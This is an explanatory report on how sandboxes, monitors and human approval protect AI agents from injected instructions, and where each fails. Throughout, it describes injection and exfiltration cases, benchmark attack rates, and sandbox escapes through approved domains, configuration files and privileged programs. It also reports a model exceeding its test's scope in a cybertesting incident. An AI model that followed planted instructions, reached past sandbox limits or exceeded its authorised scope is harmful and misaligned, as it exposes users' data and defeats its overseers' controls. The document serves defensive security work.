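# Sandboxes, monitoring and human approval as defences for AI agents against injected instructions: how they work and where they fail

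## How text from outside takes over an agent, and what each defence is meant to stop

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again until the task is finished. Each action is a tool call, such as running a command, opening a web page or sending a message. Agents now use tool calls to write software, sort email and answer customers. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, who can write instructions into it. Text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions is a prompt injection. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) calls it the most critical vulnerability in deployed agents, and the security organisation OWASP puts it first on its list of risks for language-model applications.

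People who run agents defend them mainly with sandboxes, monitors and checkpoints. A sandbox uses software outside the model to limit the files, networks and programs the agent can reach. A monitor automatically checks what the agent reads or does, and can warn, block or alert. A checkpoint makes the agent stop until a person approves.

### The loop and the planted instruction

A support employee at a company might ask an agent to summarise a customer's ticket. The model receives one long text, its context, which contains the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request and a list of tools for reading tickets, looking up customers and sending emails. The model first outputs a tool call to fetch the ticket. Ordinary software around the model runs that call and adds the ticket's text to the context. The model then processes the whole context again and produces its next output,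 which should be the summary.

Suppose the ticket opens with a complaint about an invoice, and a later paragraph contains an instruction to email the customer's account history to an outside address. An employee would find that instruction odd, but the model receives it in the same stream of tokens (word fragments) as the employee's request, and nothing in the stream reliably marks which instructions the model should follow. If the model treats the paragraph as part of its task, it outputs a call to look up the history and then a call to send it. The surrounding software runs both calls because the agent has permission to use both tools, and the employee may still get a good summary of the ticket.

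*Caging the Agents* (2026), a proposal for securing agents in healthcare, concludes from this mixing of instructions and data that injection is a structural feature of such agents and cannot be patched like an ordinary bug. Training a model to ignore every instruction from outside would not solve the problem either, because it should follow some of them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of tool documentation, which comes from outside and is useful only if it changes what the agent does. Similarly, a customer who writes "please reply to my work address" in the support ticket is giving an instruction that a good assistant follows.

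### Injection, error and overreach

The ticket is a case of indirect injection, in which the attacker's text arrives in content the agent reads. In direct injection, it arrives through the user's own prompt, usually because someone has tricked the user into pasting it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher persuaded an employee to run a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One of its steps sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. The agent completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Defences inside the model are meant to catch actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the user appeared to want the action. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped the theft.

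Both kinds of injection lead to agent compromise, in which the agent acts on an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. An agent can also do harm with no attacker present, by misreading a task or pursuing it by means nobody sanctioned. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and took actions that affected real people and organisations. A monitor that searches incoming text for planted instructions would have had nothing to find. A sandbox without internet access would have kept the actions inside the simulation, whatever their cause, and the institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

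Attackers can also gain use of an AI tool through ordinary intrusion. On October 29, 2026, thieves took $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. According to the company's account, summarised in Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026), they had spent months inside its systems, using fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and compromised internal AI tools. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) adds that they had compromised engineers' computers and used an internal AI tool to reach the wallet systems, and that the unauthorised withdrawals lasted nearly four hours. The case illustrates what security engineers call blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Access to the wallets made the internal tool worth hijacking by any method, though the case doesn't show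 how often planted text works.

### Where each defence acts

In the support ticket example, the sandbox is the last defence to act, and its limits apply regardless of intent. Even if the model has completely accepted the planted paragraph, the account history stays inside the company if the environment allows email only to the company's own domain. Rules about which outside destinations the agent's environment may send data to are called egress control. Operating-system sandboxes and virtual machines usually enforce these limits.

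A monitor can scan the ticket for the planted paragraph before the text enters the model's context, or it can examine the outgoing email before the tool call runs and check whether a request for a summary justifies it. Classifiers that judge actions in this way can catch an agent's own overreach as well as an attack. A human approval checkpoint would show the email to the employee, who can refuse it. This check is only as reliable as the employee's attention, which declines as requests accumulate, a problem known as approval fatigue.

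The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists sandboxing, minimal access rights, monitoring and audit logs among the established controls available to companies that deploy agents. It also says work on defending against injection is ongoing.

Three rates measure how well a defence works. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops. Because dangerous actions are rare, most alarms can be false even when the false alarm rate is low. Suppose the support agent makes 10,000 tool calls in a month and 10 of them are dangerous. A monitor with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 1% would stop 9 of the dangerous calls and about 100 harmless ones, so about eleven of every twelve alarms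 would be false.

The failure rates of successive defences can be multiplied only if the defences fail independently. If the model follows 2% of planted instructions and a monitor misses 10% of the resulting actions, then 0.2% of attacks should get through both, assuming independence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the defences, trying to make them fail together.

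### How often attacks succeed against the model alone

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a public competition with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools such as email or shopping systems; in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a graphical interface by mouse and keyboard. Each scenario specified the user's task, where the attacker's text would appear and the harmful action the attacker had to bring about. In one, the attacker had to make an assistant that was checking for urgent email mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent's final reply also gave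 the user no sign that anything had gone wrong.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts, and every model was successfully attacked at least once. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 8.5%. Across all models, the rate was 4.82% in tool use, 3.13% in graphical interfaces and 2.51% in coding, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in graphical interfaces was 16.2%. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at least once in all 37 scenarios in the final count, compared with 13 for Opus 4.5. General ability did not reliably predict resistance, since scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with attack success and the correlation was not statistically significant.

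Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because the attackers could read the conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, which a real attacker seldom does. The concealment rule, however, lowers the rates. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro caused the harmful action about 16% of the time, but only about half of those also passed the check on the model's reply, so the headline figure leaves out many harmful actions that the user might have noticed afterwards. Attackers kept finding successful attacks at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

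The models in that competition are now a year or more old, and most of the later figures come from Anthropic, which publishes injection results in its models' system cards (safety reports). VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers in June 2026 and found that they differed in what they tested and disclosed, so the companies can't be quickly ranked. Even Anthropic's record is patchy, and the figures for its models come from several sources. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, published by The Decoder, gives those for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat took those for Opus 4.6 from the system card. Anthropic's article on containment gives those for Opus 4.7, and TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

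| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming (Gray Swan) | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100, adaptive | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer indirect-injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | TechFeed |
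| Claude Opus 5 | Newer indirect-injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | TechFeed |

The results in the table are not all comparable, because the tests changed. TechFeed reports that Claude models had nearly saturated the Agent Red Teaming benchmark and that Anthropic moved to a new one with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 can be fairly compared because they were measured on the same test, and Opus 5 did much better. The setting can matter more than the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but in a graphical interface the attack success rate was 78.6%, and added safeguards lowered it only to 57.1%.

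The cards from the second half of 2026 report further gains. Anthropic wrote in July that, among its tests of agent safety, Opus 5 had improved most in resistance to injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 scenarios in browser tests. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, that result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 calls that model the company's most robust to date on the external injection benchmark. The score depends partly on the product around the model, since a blocking classifier can pass a request to the older Opus 4.8, which then answers instead. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of September 22. Seven weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing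 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next pair of models, so these figures go out of date quickly.

A 0.1% success rate per attempt understates the risk, because attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would grow to about 9.5% over 100 attempts. Opus 4.7's measured rate is lower, at 5–6%, probably because some scenarios resist every attempt while others fail early, but it is still some fifty times the single-attempt rate. Anthropic points out that attackers also don't need to pick a target, since one email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that falls for it. The competition did not test direct injection, and its rates are a poor guide to that risk, as the phishing exercise showed with 24 thefts in 25 runs.

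Checks around the model lower the rate of successful attacks. In an earlier browser test where an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic measured a success rate of 8.0% against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with its improved safeguards.

### Whether injection can be removed altogether

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that the standard view of injection as instructions hidden in data misses the cases that will matter most. They imagine an email requesting a travel refund, with a statement that the head of department has approved it. Nothing in the email looks like an attack, and whether the agent should act depends on whether the statement is true. They describe such cases using contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting, which cover who sends the information,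 who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what authority it moves. An attacker succeeds by giving a false account of one of these that would make the action proper if it were true. For example, the planted paragraph in the support ticket would be harder to dismiss if it included a claim that the account manager had already agreed.

The proof starts with an agent that has some verified evidence and some claims it cannot verify, and compares two situations that look identical to it. In one, the approval is real and the action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has invented the approval without contradicting anything the agent has verified. Because the agent observes the same thing in both, it must act with the same probability, *p*, in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1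 − *p*. For such a pair, the miss rate and the false alarm rate always add up to 1, and training cannot change the sum. Making the agent more cautious lowers the miss rate but raises the false alarm rate by the same amount.

The experiments suggest that present systems do badly on such pairs. Two of Meta's injection classifiers scored between 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing, at distinguishing emails that falsely claimed authority from neutral ones with otherwise identical text. In another test, the user's request did not authorise an email assistant to send anything. A version of Llama trained to resist injection still replied to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority, compared with 54.0% for the ordinary version. When an automated attacker could revise its emails for up to 15 rounds, it got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67%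 for unrevised emails. That last result needs some care because the attacker had the assistant's system prompt. Any sent email also counted as a success, however trivial, so the result measures confusion about authority more than damage.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) similarly says that the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories. It cites a 2025 attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers, that worked in half of tests. Filters that sort inputs into malicious and ordinary usually miss such attacks, because spotting them means spotting a lie, often without the necessary facts. OpenAI models its remedy on customer service, where a company expects callers to deceive its staff sometimes and so caps the refunds that any one employee can give. The comparison is a good one, but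 it understates the risk with agents. A story that fools one clerk may fail with another whose temperament and experience differ, while copies of one model are likely to share the same weakness.

There are also reasons to doubt that users will always face this problem. The theorem applies only where there are two states the agent cannot tell apart, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say it does not prove that such states will always exist. That depends on what the agent can check. Verifying a cryptographic signature on the sender's identity, looking at company records or asking the user would each let it tell some of these pairs apart. Clearer instructions also helped in their tests. When an email thread mixed an authorised request with an unauthorised one, GPT-5.4 acted on the unauthorised one in 34% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Once the user had stated that outside communication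 needed sign-off, both rates fell to zero, though the rate for the older GPT-5.2 fell only from 65% to 12%.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that injection may never be fully solved. The company also expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person does. The two statements are compatible, just as banks can operate even though people have never eliminated fraud.

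The evidence suggests that attack rates will keep falling for the kinds of attack that benchmarks contain, but it gives no reason to expect them to reach zero where an agent must act on claims it cannot check. For those cases, the proof also shows the drawbacks of the outer defences. A sandbox that forbids outside email sets *p* to zero for that action, which protects the account history but makes a customer who really needs it sent to an accountant wait. A checkpoint can add evidence instead. The employee can call the account manager to ask whether anyone agreed to release the history, but this takes the employee's time on every such request, including honest ones.

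## Setting up the sandbox: files, network and credentials

A sandbox protects only what someone has placed out of the agent's reach. A coding agent asked to repair a failing test, for example, needs the project's files, permission to run programs and perhaps access to one website that supplies software packages. It doesn't need the developer's cloud credentials, which are usually in a hidden folder on the same computer. Whoever sets up the sandbox has to decide what the agent may read, what it may change, where it may send data and where to keep the credentials.

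### Reading and writing files

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox for shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command can by default read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. No built-in list protects those files, so the user has to block them by name. A stricter option is to block the entire home directory and reopen only the project folder, which works because the rule for the narrower path takes precedence.

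By default, an agent in a container or virtual machine can access only the folders that someone has mounted, or made available inside it. But project folders often contain secrets. Anthropic's guide to deploying agents securely advises removing files with database passwords, registry tokens and private keys before mounting a folder, even if the agent can only read it. It also suggests copying in only the source files that the task needs.

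Write access is more restricted by default. Sandboxed commands in Claude Code can change files only in the project folder, a temporary folder and any others the user adds. Even in those folders, the sandbox blocks changes to the files from which Claude Code loads its settings and code. A command that could edit those files could grant itself new permissions, or add a program that Claude Code would later run outside the sandbox. The sandbox also protects the startup files that run whenever the developer opens a terminal. Users can't exempt any of these files without switching off file isolation altogether.

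Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a standalone version of the sandbox that can enclose the whole agent program. On Linux, this version builds its list of protected files only at launch, so the list doesn't cover a code repository that the agent downloads or creates later. Anthropic advises users to review the writable folders after an unattended run.

If the agent only has to analyse code, a read-only mount avoids the problem. For tasks that require edits, an overlay filesystem stores the agent's changes in a separate layer, which a person can inspect and then apply or discard. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, has a mode that lets it edit files but not delete them.

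### Where the agent can send data

Outbound traffic is easiest to control when the sandboxed program has no network connection of its own. On Linux, Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a separate network namespace, a private view of the network with no route to the outside. On macOS, the operating system by default blocks every connection except the one to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests. Linux commands also reach the network through a proxy. On both systems, the proxy checks each requested hostname against an allowlist, which starts empty. A program that ignores the proxy can't connect at all, so a compromised agent can't avoid the allowlist that way, but many database clients also stop working.

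When a command tries to connect to a host that isn't on the list, the usual response is to ask the user. A stricter setting refuses the connection without asking.

The proxy can normally read a request's hostname but not its encrypted contents, so it can't distinguish a routine request to a code-hosting site from one that uploads the developer's files there. Data can therefore leave through an approved domain, and Anthropic warns that any sandbox with network access can leak whatever the agent can read. A short allowlist helps, but it may help very little if the sites on it are large and general-purpose.

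File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without network isolation, a compromised agent could send out any keys it can read. Without file isolation, it could alter the system to escape the sandbox and regain network access.

### Keeping credentials outside

Agents often need to use a credential, for example to download private code, but rarely need direct access to it. Anthropic recommends keeping the credential with a proxy outside the sandbox. The agent sends its request without the credential, and the proxy checks the destination, adds the credential and forwards the request. An instruction to steal the credential then fails, because the agent's environment doesn't contain it.

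Some programs won't start without a credential. Claude Code can give them a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value only on requests to approved hosts. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this, so using a placeholder takes more setup than a simple block.

The proxy can also narrow what a credential permits. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the sandbox holds a limited credential for git, the system programmers use to store and share versions of code. A proxy outside the sandbox checks the details of each operation, such as whether the agent is sending changes only to the branch configured for the task. If the operation passes, the proxy attaches the token that the code-hosting service accepts.

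These measures prevent theft of credentials better than misuse. If the proxy adds a powerful key to every request for an approved service, a compromised agent can still do anything there that the key allows. Narrow, short-lived tokens reduce the damage. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the sandbox in Cowork's cloud sessions holds only tokens that expire within hours, and the tokens for connectors, which link the agent to services such as email, never enter it.

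### What enforces the limits

Programs access files and networks through system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel. The main isolation methods differ in which kernel handles these calls.

An operating-system sandbox uses the computer's own kernel to restrict a process and every process it starts, so a script can't escape the limits by launching another program. Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux both work this way, and they barely slow the process. But the confined program shares the kernel with everything else on the computer, so a flaw in the kernel could let it out. gVisor, an open-source isolation project, describes such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". The project has an interest in the comparison, but Anthropic's deployment guide raises the same concern, which also applies to ordinary containers.

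gVisor adds a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program between the container and the host. If a confined program asks for its process number, gVisor looks up the answer in its own table, and the host's kernel never receives the request. For other requests gVisor makes limited system calls of its own, but it never passes the program's call straight through. An attacker would have to exploit both gVisor and the host's kernel, which share no code. The price depends on the work. Anthropic's guide puts the overhead at roughly zero for pure computation and a factor of two for simple system calls. Tasks that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower, which could matter a great deal to an agent that builds large software projects.

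A virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel. The processor's hardware separates it from the host, and software called a hypervisor manages the boundary. A virtual machine usually needs more memory and takes longer to start, although Firecracker, a stripped-down virtual machine system, can start in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of overhead. Virtual machines aren't automatically safer than gVisor, even though they have the best reputation for isolation. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the code that imitates hardware devices can be more complex than a simple system call and can contain exploitable flaws.

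There is little direct evidence for ranking these methods. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers test isolation designs against attackers but almost never compare them on a shared benchmark. The usual ranking is therefore based on how the systems are built, not on comparable escape rates. For injected instructions, the choice of method may also matter less than the choice of permissions, because even a flawless virtual machine doesn't protect a credentials file mounted inside it.

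### Anthropic's three arrangements

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it had applied these methods in three products. The chat service claude.ai runs code in a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code runs on the developer's computer, with an operating-system sandbox and approval prompts. Cowork was designed for people who may never have used a command line, and its first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer.

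| | claude.ai | Claude Code with its sandbox on | Cowork, original design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | gVisor container on a server | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Full virtual machine |
| Blast radius | The temporary container | The local project folder | The folder the user has mounted |
| Running cost | Starting a container | Very little delay | Starting a whole virtual machine |
| Skill demanded of the user | None | Must understand shell commands | None |

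Anthropic's principle is to match the strength of the isolation to the user's ability to supervise the agent. Developers can often judge whether a command is dangerous, so Claude Code can ask them to decide on exceptions. Office workers shouldn't have to make that judgement, so Cowork needs a boundary that doesn't depend on it.

Two of the entries are too favourable. The blast radius for Claude Code describes what a command can change, but by default a command can read far more than the project folder. Cowork's users don't need to understand commands, but they still choose which folder to mount and which services to connect, and those choices determine most of what a compromised agent could damage.

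Since May, Anthropic has moved Cowork sessions to its cloud by default, although existing desktop deployments can still run them locally. Claude Code's sandbox remains off until the user or an administrator turns it on.

### Who can grant an exception

In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the limits, because some legitimate commands fail under them. When a command fails this way, the agent can ask to rerun it without the sandbox. Depending on the settings, the request goes to a person or a classifier for approval, or the command runs without any check. If the user has previously allowed that kind of command, the permission also covers the unsandboxed retry.

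This makes the sandbox weaker than its kernel-level enforcement suggests. If an injected instruction can lead the agent to request an exception that a tired user then approves, the attacker doesn't need a flaw in Seatbelt or bubblewrap. The original Cowork design prevented this by running the agent itself inside the virtual machine. No component outside the machine had the authority to let a command out, so an attacker would have needed a flaw in the isolation or a path that the isolation rules already permitted.

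Anthropic gave up part of this design because Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. It moved the agent's loop onto the host computer, so that the agent could still respond and help fix the fault, and left code execution inside the virtual machine. The company says the change had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs. That is reasonable for code, but in local sessions the agent's own file tools and web fetches now run on the host too. The application's permission checks limit them, but the hypervisor no longer does. In the newer cloud sessions, the loop and the code both run inside the sandbox again, and all traffic leaving it passes through a proxy that the sandbox can't reconfigure.

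Claude Code users can close the exception too. One setting disables unsandboxed retries, so commands that can't work inside the sandbox fail unless someone has excluded them from it in advance. Another prevents the program from starting if the sandbox isn't available. By default, it runs without one. Administrators can impose both settings across a company and have Claude Code ignore any repository settings that would loosen the sandbox.

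### An instruction to send out a credentials file

Suppose the agent reads a document with a planted instruction to send the user's cloud credentials file to an outside address, and the model follows it.

In claude.ai, the attempt fails at the file boundary because the command runs in a container on a server and the file is on the user's own computer. If the user had uploaded the file to the conversation, only the network policy could block the attempt. On the Enterprise plan, that policy allows no network access by default. A compromised agent could still misuse the other files in the session, give the user a false answer or act through any connected service.

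In Claude Code with the sandbox on and its default settings, the agent can read the credentials file. The sandbox stops the attempt to send it out because the outside address isn't on the allowlist. With ordinary manual approval, the user then decides whether to allow the connection, so the protection depends on that decision. A strict allowlist would refuse the connection without asking. If the user had blocked the credentials file, a shell command would fail earlier, when it tried to read the file.

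Blocking shell commands from reading a file doesn't block Claude Code's built-in file and web tools, which run outside this sandbox and follow separate permission rules. The user has to deny access to the file in those rules too. Running the entire program inside a container or virtual machine puts all of these tools behind one boundary. Even then, the agent could damage the project's code, and a developer who later ran that code elsewhere wouldn't have the sandbox's protection. Any credentials the agent has read have also gone to the model provider as part of the context, whether or not they reached the attacker.

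In Cowork's original design, the file boundary again stops the attempt. The virtual machine contains only the mounted folder and a few supporting files. Cowork's own credentials stay in the host computer's keychain, its encrypted store for secrets. If the user had saved a copy of the cloud credentials in the mounted folder, the network allowlist would be the next barrier. The agent could still corrupt the folder or send its contents out through an approved domain.

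These outcomes depend on the isolation working as designed, and it has sometimes failed. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM* reports that researchers broke out of the virtual machine in July 2026 and could read credentials elsewhere on a Mac.

### When the user supplies the instruction

The phishing exercise of February 2026 tested the hardest version of this example, because the instruction came from the user. The theft succeeded in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so the result shows how reliably Claude Code carried out this particular attack, but it is weak evidence of how often phishing prompts succeed in general.

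The model had little reason to refuse, because developers regularly ask coding agents to work with cloud accounts. Anthropic says a human contractor given that script would have done the same.

A monitor would have had similar trouble. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one with two checks. The first scans the results of tool calls for planted instructions, but in the phishing exercise the instruction had arrived in the user's own message. The second compares each action with what the user has asked for. It can stop an agent from sending out credentials when following instructions on a web page, because the user never requested that, but in the exercise the user apparently had requested it.

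Anthropic has since added a rule that the monitoring classifier should never approve sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A user who wants to send them anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. The rule fits the phishing case well, but the classifier will sometimes fail to recognise that an action sends secrets out.

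In a sandbox, a block on the credentials folder would have stopped the agent from reading the file, and an egress rule would have stopped it from sending the contents. But if the proxy had asked the employee to approve the unknown address, they might well have done so, because the attacker had deceived them into believing the original prompt was routine. Protection against phishing therefore calls for an allowlist that the user can't extend on the spot.

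After the exercise, staff posted the working prompt in an internal chat for discussion. Someone pointed out that some of the company's own agents read that chat, so staff added a distinctive string of text to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### What sandboxing saves and what it costs

In Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%, because commands that stay inside the sandbox can run without approval. Users approve nearly all the prompts they see, so most prompts add little protection. The 84% figure doesn't measure how many attacks sandboxing prevents. It also comes from employees of the company that makes the tool, who may have unusually well-configured projects.

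The main drawback of sandboxing is maintenance. Anthropic calls it safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A new package source, for example, has to be added to the allowlist. Docker, a common tool for running containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and many database clients can't connect from it.

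When a command doesn't work in the sandbox, the usual remedy is to exclude it, but an excluded command runs with the user's full access. A broad exclusion can undo much of the protection. For example, if the excluded command runs a script in the project folder, the agent may be able to edit that script first and so run its own code outside the sandbox. A strict sandbox can therefore become rather loose after a few months of reasonable exceptions. Where possible, it is safer to keep the command inside and permit only the one folder or host it needs.

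The operating system can add to the setup work. Claude Code's sandbox runs on macOS and Linux but not directly on Windows, where developers need a Linux environment or a separate container or virtual machine. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) shows that Windows support is possible, since OpenAI's coding agent enforces file and network limits on all three systems.

Isolation can also hide the agent from the company's own security team. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the processes on each computer for signs of an attack. When code runs in Cowork's local virtual machine, this software detects only a single process and can't inspect what happens inside it. In cloud sessions, it can't monitor the sandbox at all, because the work happens on Anthropic's servers.

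As a partial answer, Anthropic lets administrators export event logs, but reading logs afterwards is slower than watching events live. The logs may also lack the detail an investigator needs. Anthropic says the standard export in its version for government agencies records which tool the agent called, how long the call took, whether it succeeded and whether anyone approved it. To see what the agent sent, administrators must separately turn on content capture, which copies prompts, responses and possibly secrets into another system that the agency must protect.

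## How sandboxes have been breached, and what to check

In most published breaches, the isolation software worked as designed. Data left by a route that someone had approved, or a program outside the sandbox ran something the agent had written inside it. Agents have less often defeated a kernel or a hypervisor, although the strongest models became much better at this during 2026. The right repair depends on which of these happened. Tightening the allowlist can close an approved route, which a stronger virtual machine cannot do, but it does little about a flaw in the kernel.

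### Data sent to an approved destination

Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, where the model runs, so its network allowlist included the address of Anthropic's API. That address also accepts file uploads from any Anthropic customer. An outside party reported that an attacker could exploit this by getting a malicious file into the user's folder. The file contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's own account. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account. The proxy let the files through because the destination was on the allowlist.

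Anthropic says it used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations but now thinks of each entry as a grant of capabilities. Approving a domain gives a compromised agent every function it can reach there, including those the operator never intended it to use.

Anthropic fixed the fault by adding another proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's own address. This proxy forwards only requests that carry the machine's own session token, so a request with an attacker's key fails. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell whether a request came from Cowork or from another customer's program.

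The fix protects only one destination. To protect another approved site in the same way, someone would have to work out which accounts and functions the agent legitimately needs there and write a rule that recognises them. If the site offers nothing like a session token to check, removing it from the approved list may be safer. Logs are a poor substitute for these measures because, as Anthropic points out, when planted text has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

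### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

Claude Code asks users whether they trust a new folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported several vulnerabilities in the program, three of which let code run before this question appeared. The most direct one could affect a developer who downloaded a stranger's repository to review a proposed change. The repository's settings file could define a hook, a command that the program runs automatically at a certain point. Claude Code read project settings during startup, so the hook ran before the developer had agreed to trust the folder.

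This attack didn't depend on persuading a model, so a model's resistance to injection was irrelevant. Limits on the agent's shell commands probably wouldn't have helped either, because the program itself started the command.

Anthropic fixed all three faults by waiting to read or run project settings until the user answers yes to the trust question. It advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and listening for local connections with the same suspicion as a request from the internet. The fix still depends on the user's answer. A developer who downloads a repository to review it has an obvious reason to click yes, and the settings then take effect.

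### Files that other programs run later

A rule that lets an agent write only inside the project folder doesn't control what other programs do with the files there. A code editor may search the folder for a Python installation and start it, an extension may scan the folder's git data, and a task runner may load the project's tasks. These programs usually run with the developer's full access. If the agent can write a file that one of them treats as an instruction, that program will act on it outside the sandbox, where it can do things the agent can't.

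Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) documented seven such breaches and related ones in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*. They work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI agents. Over several months they found and reproduced the faults in Cursor, an AI code editor; OpenAI's Codex; and two Google coding tools, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. They sort the causes into four failure modes.

| Failure mode | Findings | Products | Status in July 2026 |
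|---|---|---|---|
| Project configuration that other programs execute | 4 | Cursor (3), Antigravity (1) | Cursor's fixed; Google rated its own hard to exploit |
| A list of forbidden operations with gaps | 1 | Antigravity | Google rated it hard to exploit |
| Commands approved by name | 1 | Codex | Fixed; OpenAI paid a high-severity bounty |
| A privileged background program within reach | 1 | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Fixed |

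Most of the findings involve configuration files. Software teams use these files to tell machines how to build, test and start a project, and they assume that one colleague wrote each file and another will review it. Cohen and colleagues recommend treating any configuration that can start a program as sensitive, and asking for explicit approval when an agent creates or changes it. The overlay filesystem described earlier also helps, if the person reviewing the agent's changes checks the configuration as carefully as the code.

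Antigravity's list had a gap because its macOS sandbox profile allowed every operation except those it listed. Such a list is safe only if it includes every dangerous operation the operating system offers, and someone has to update it as the system changes. An omission does less harm in a profile that denies everything by default, because it breaks a feature instead of leaving a dangerous operation allowed.

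In the Codex case, the product let some commands run without approval because their names suggested that they only read data. But options can make a harmless-looking command write files or start another program. A sound approval rule therefore has to be based on the whole command, including its options, and on the folder it runs in and the settings it loads.

The background program was Docker, which typically has wide access to the computer. An agent that can contact Docker can use it to do things that the sandbox forbids the agent to do directly. Docker does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, which is a nuisance to developers but gives some protection against this attack. Excluding Docker commands from the sandbox removes that protection. Cohen and colleagues cite only one security advisory for this finding, although it affected three products, so users of each should confirm the fix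 with its maker.

Google downgraded the two Antigravity reports because an attacker would need either social engineering or a user who trusts a repository containing an indirect injection. Cohen and colleagues list no patch for either report. Google's reasoning is fair for an attack on one chosen developer, but much less reassuring if an attacker plants the same text in many repositories and waits. Developers open other people's code every day, and coding agents are built to read it.

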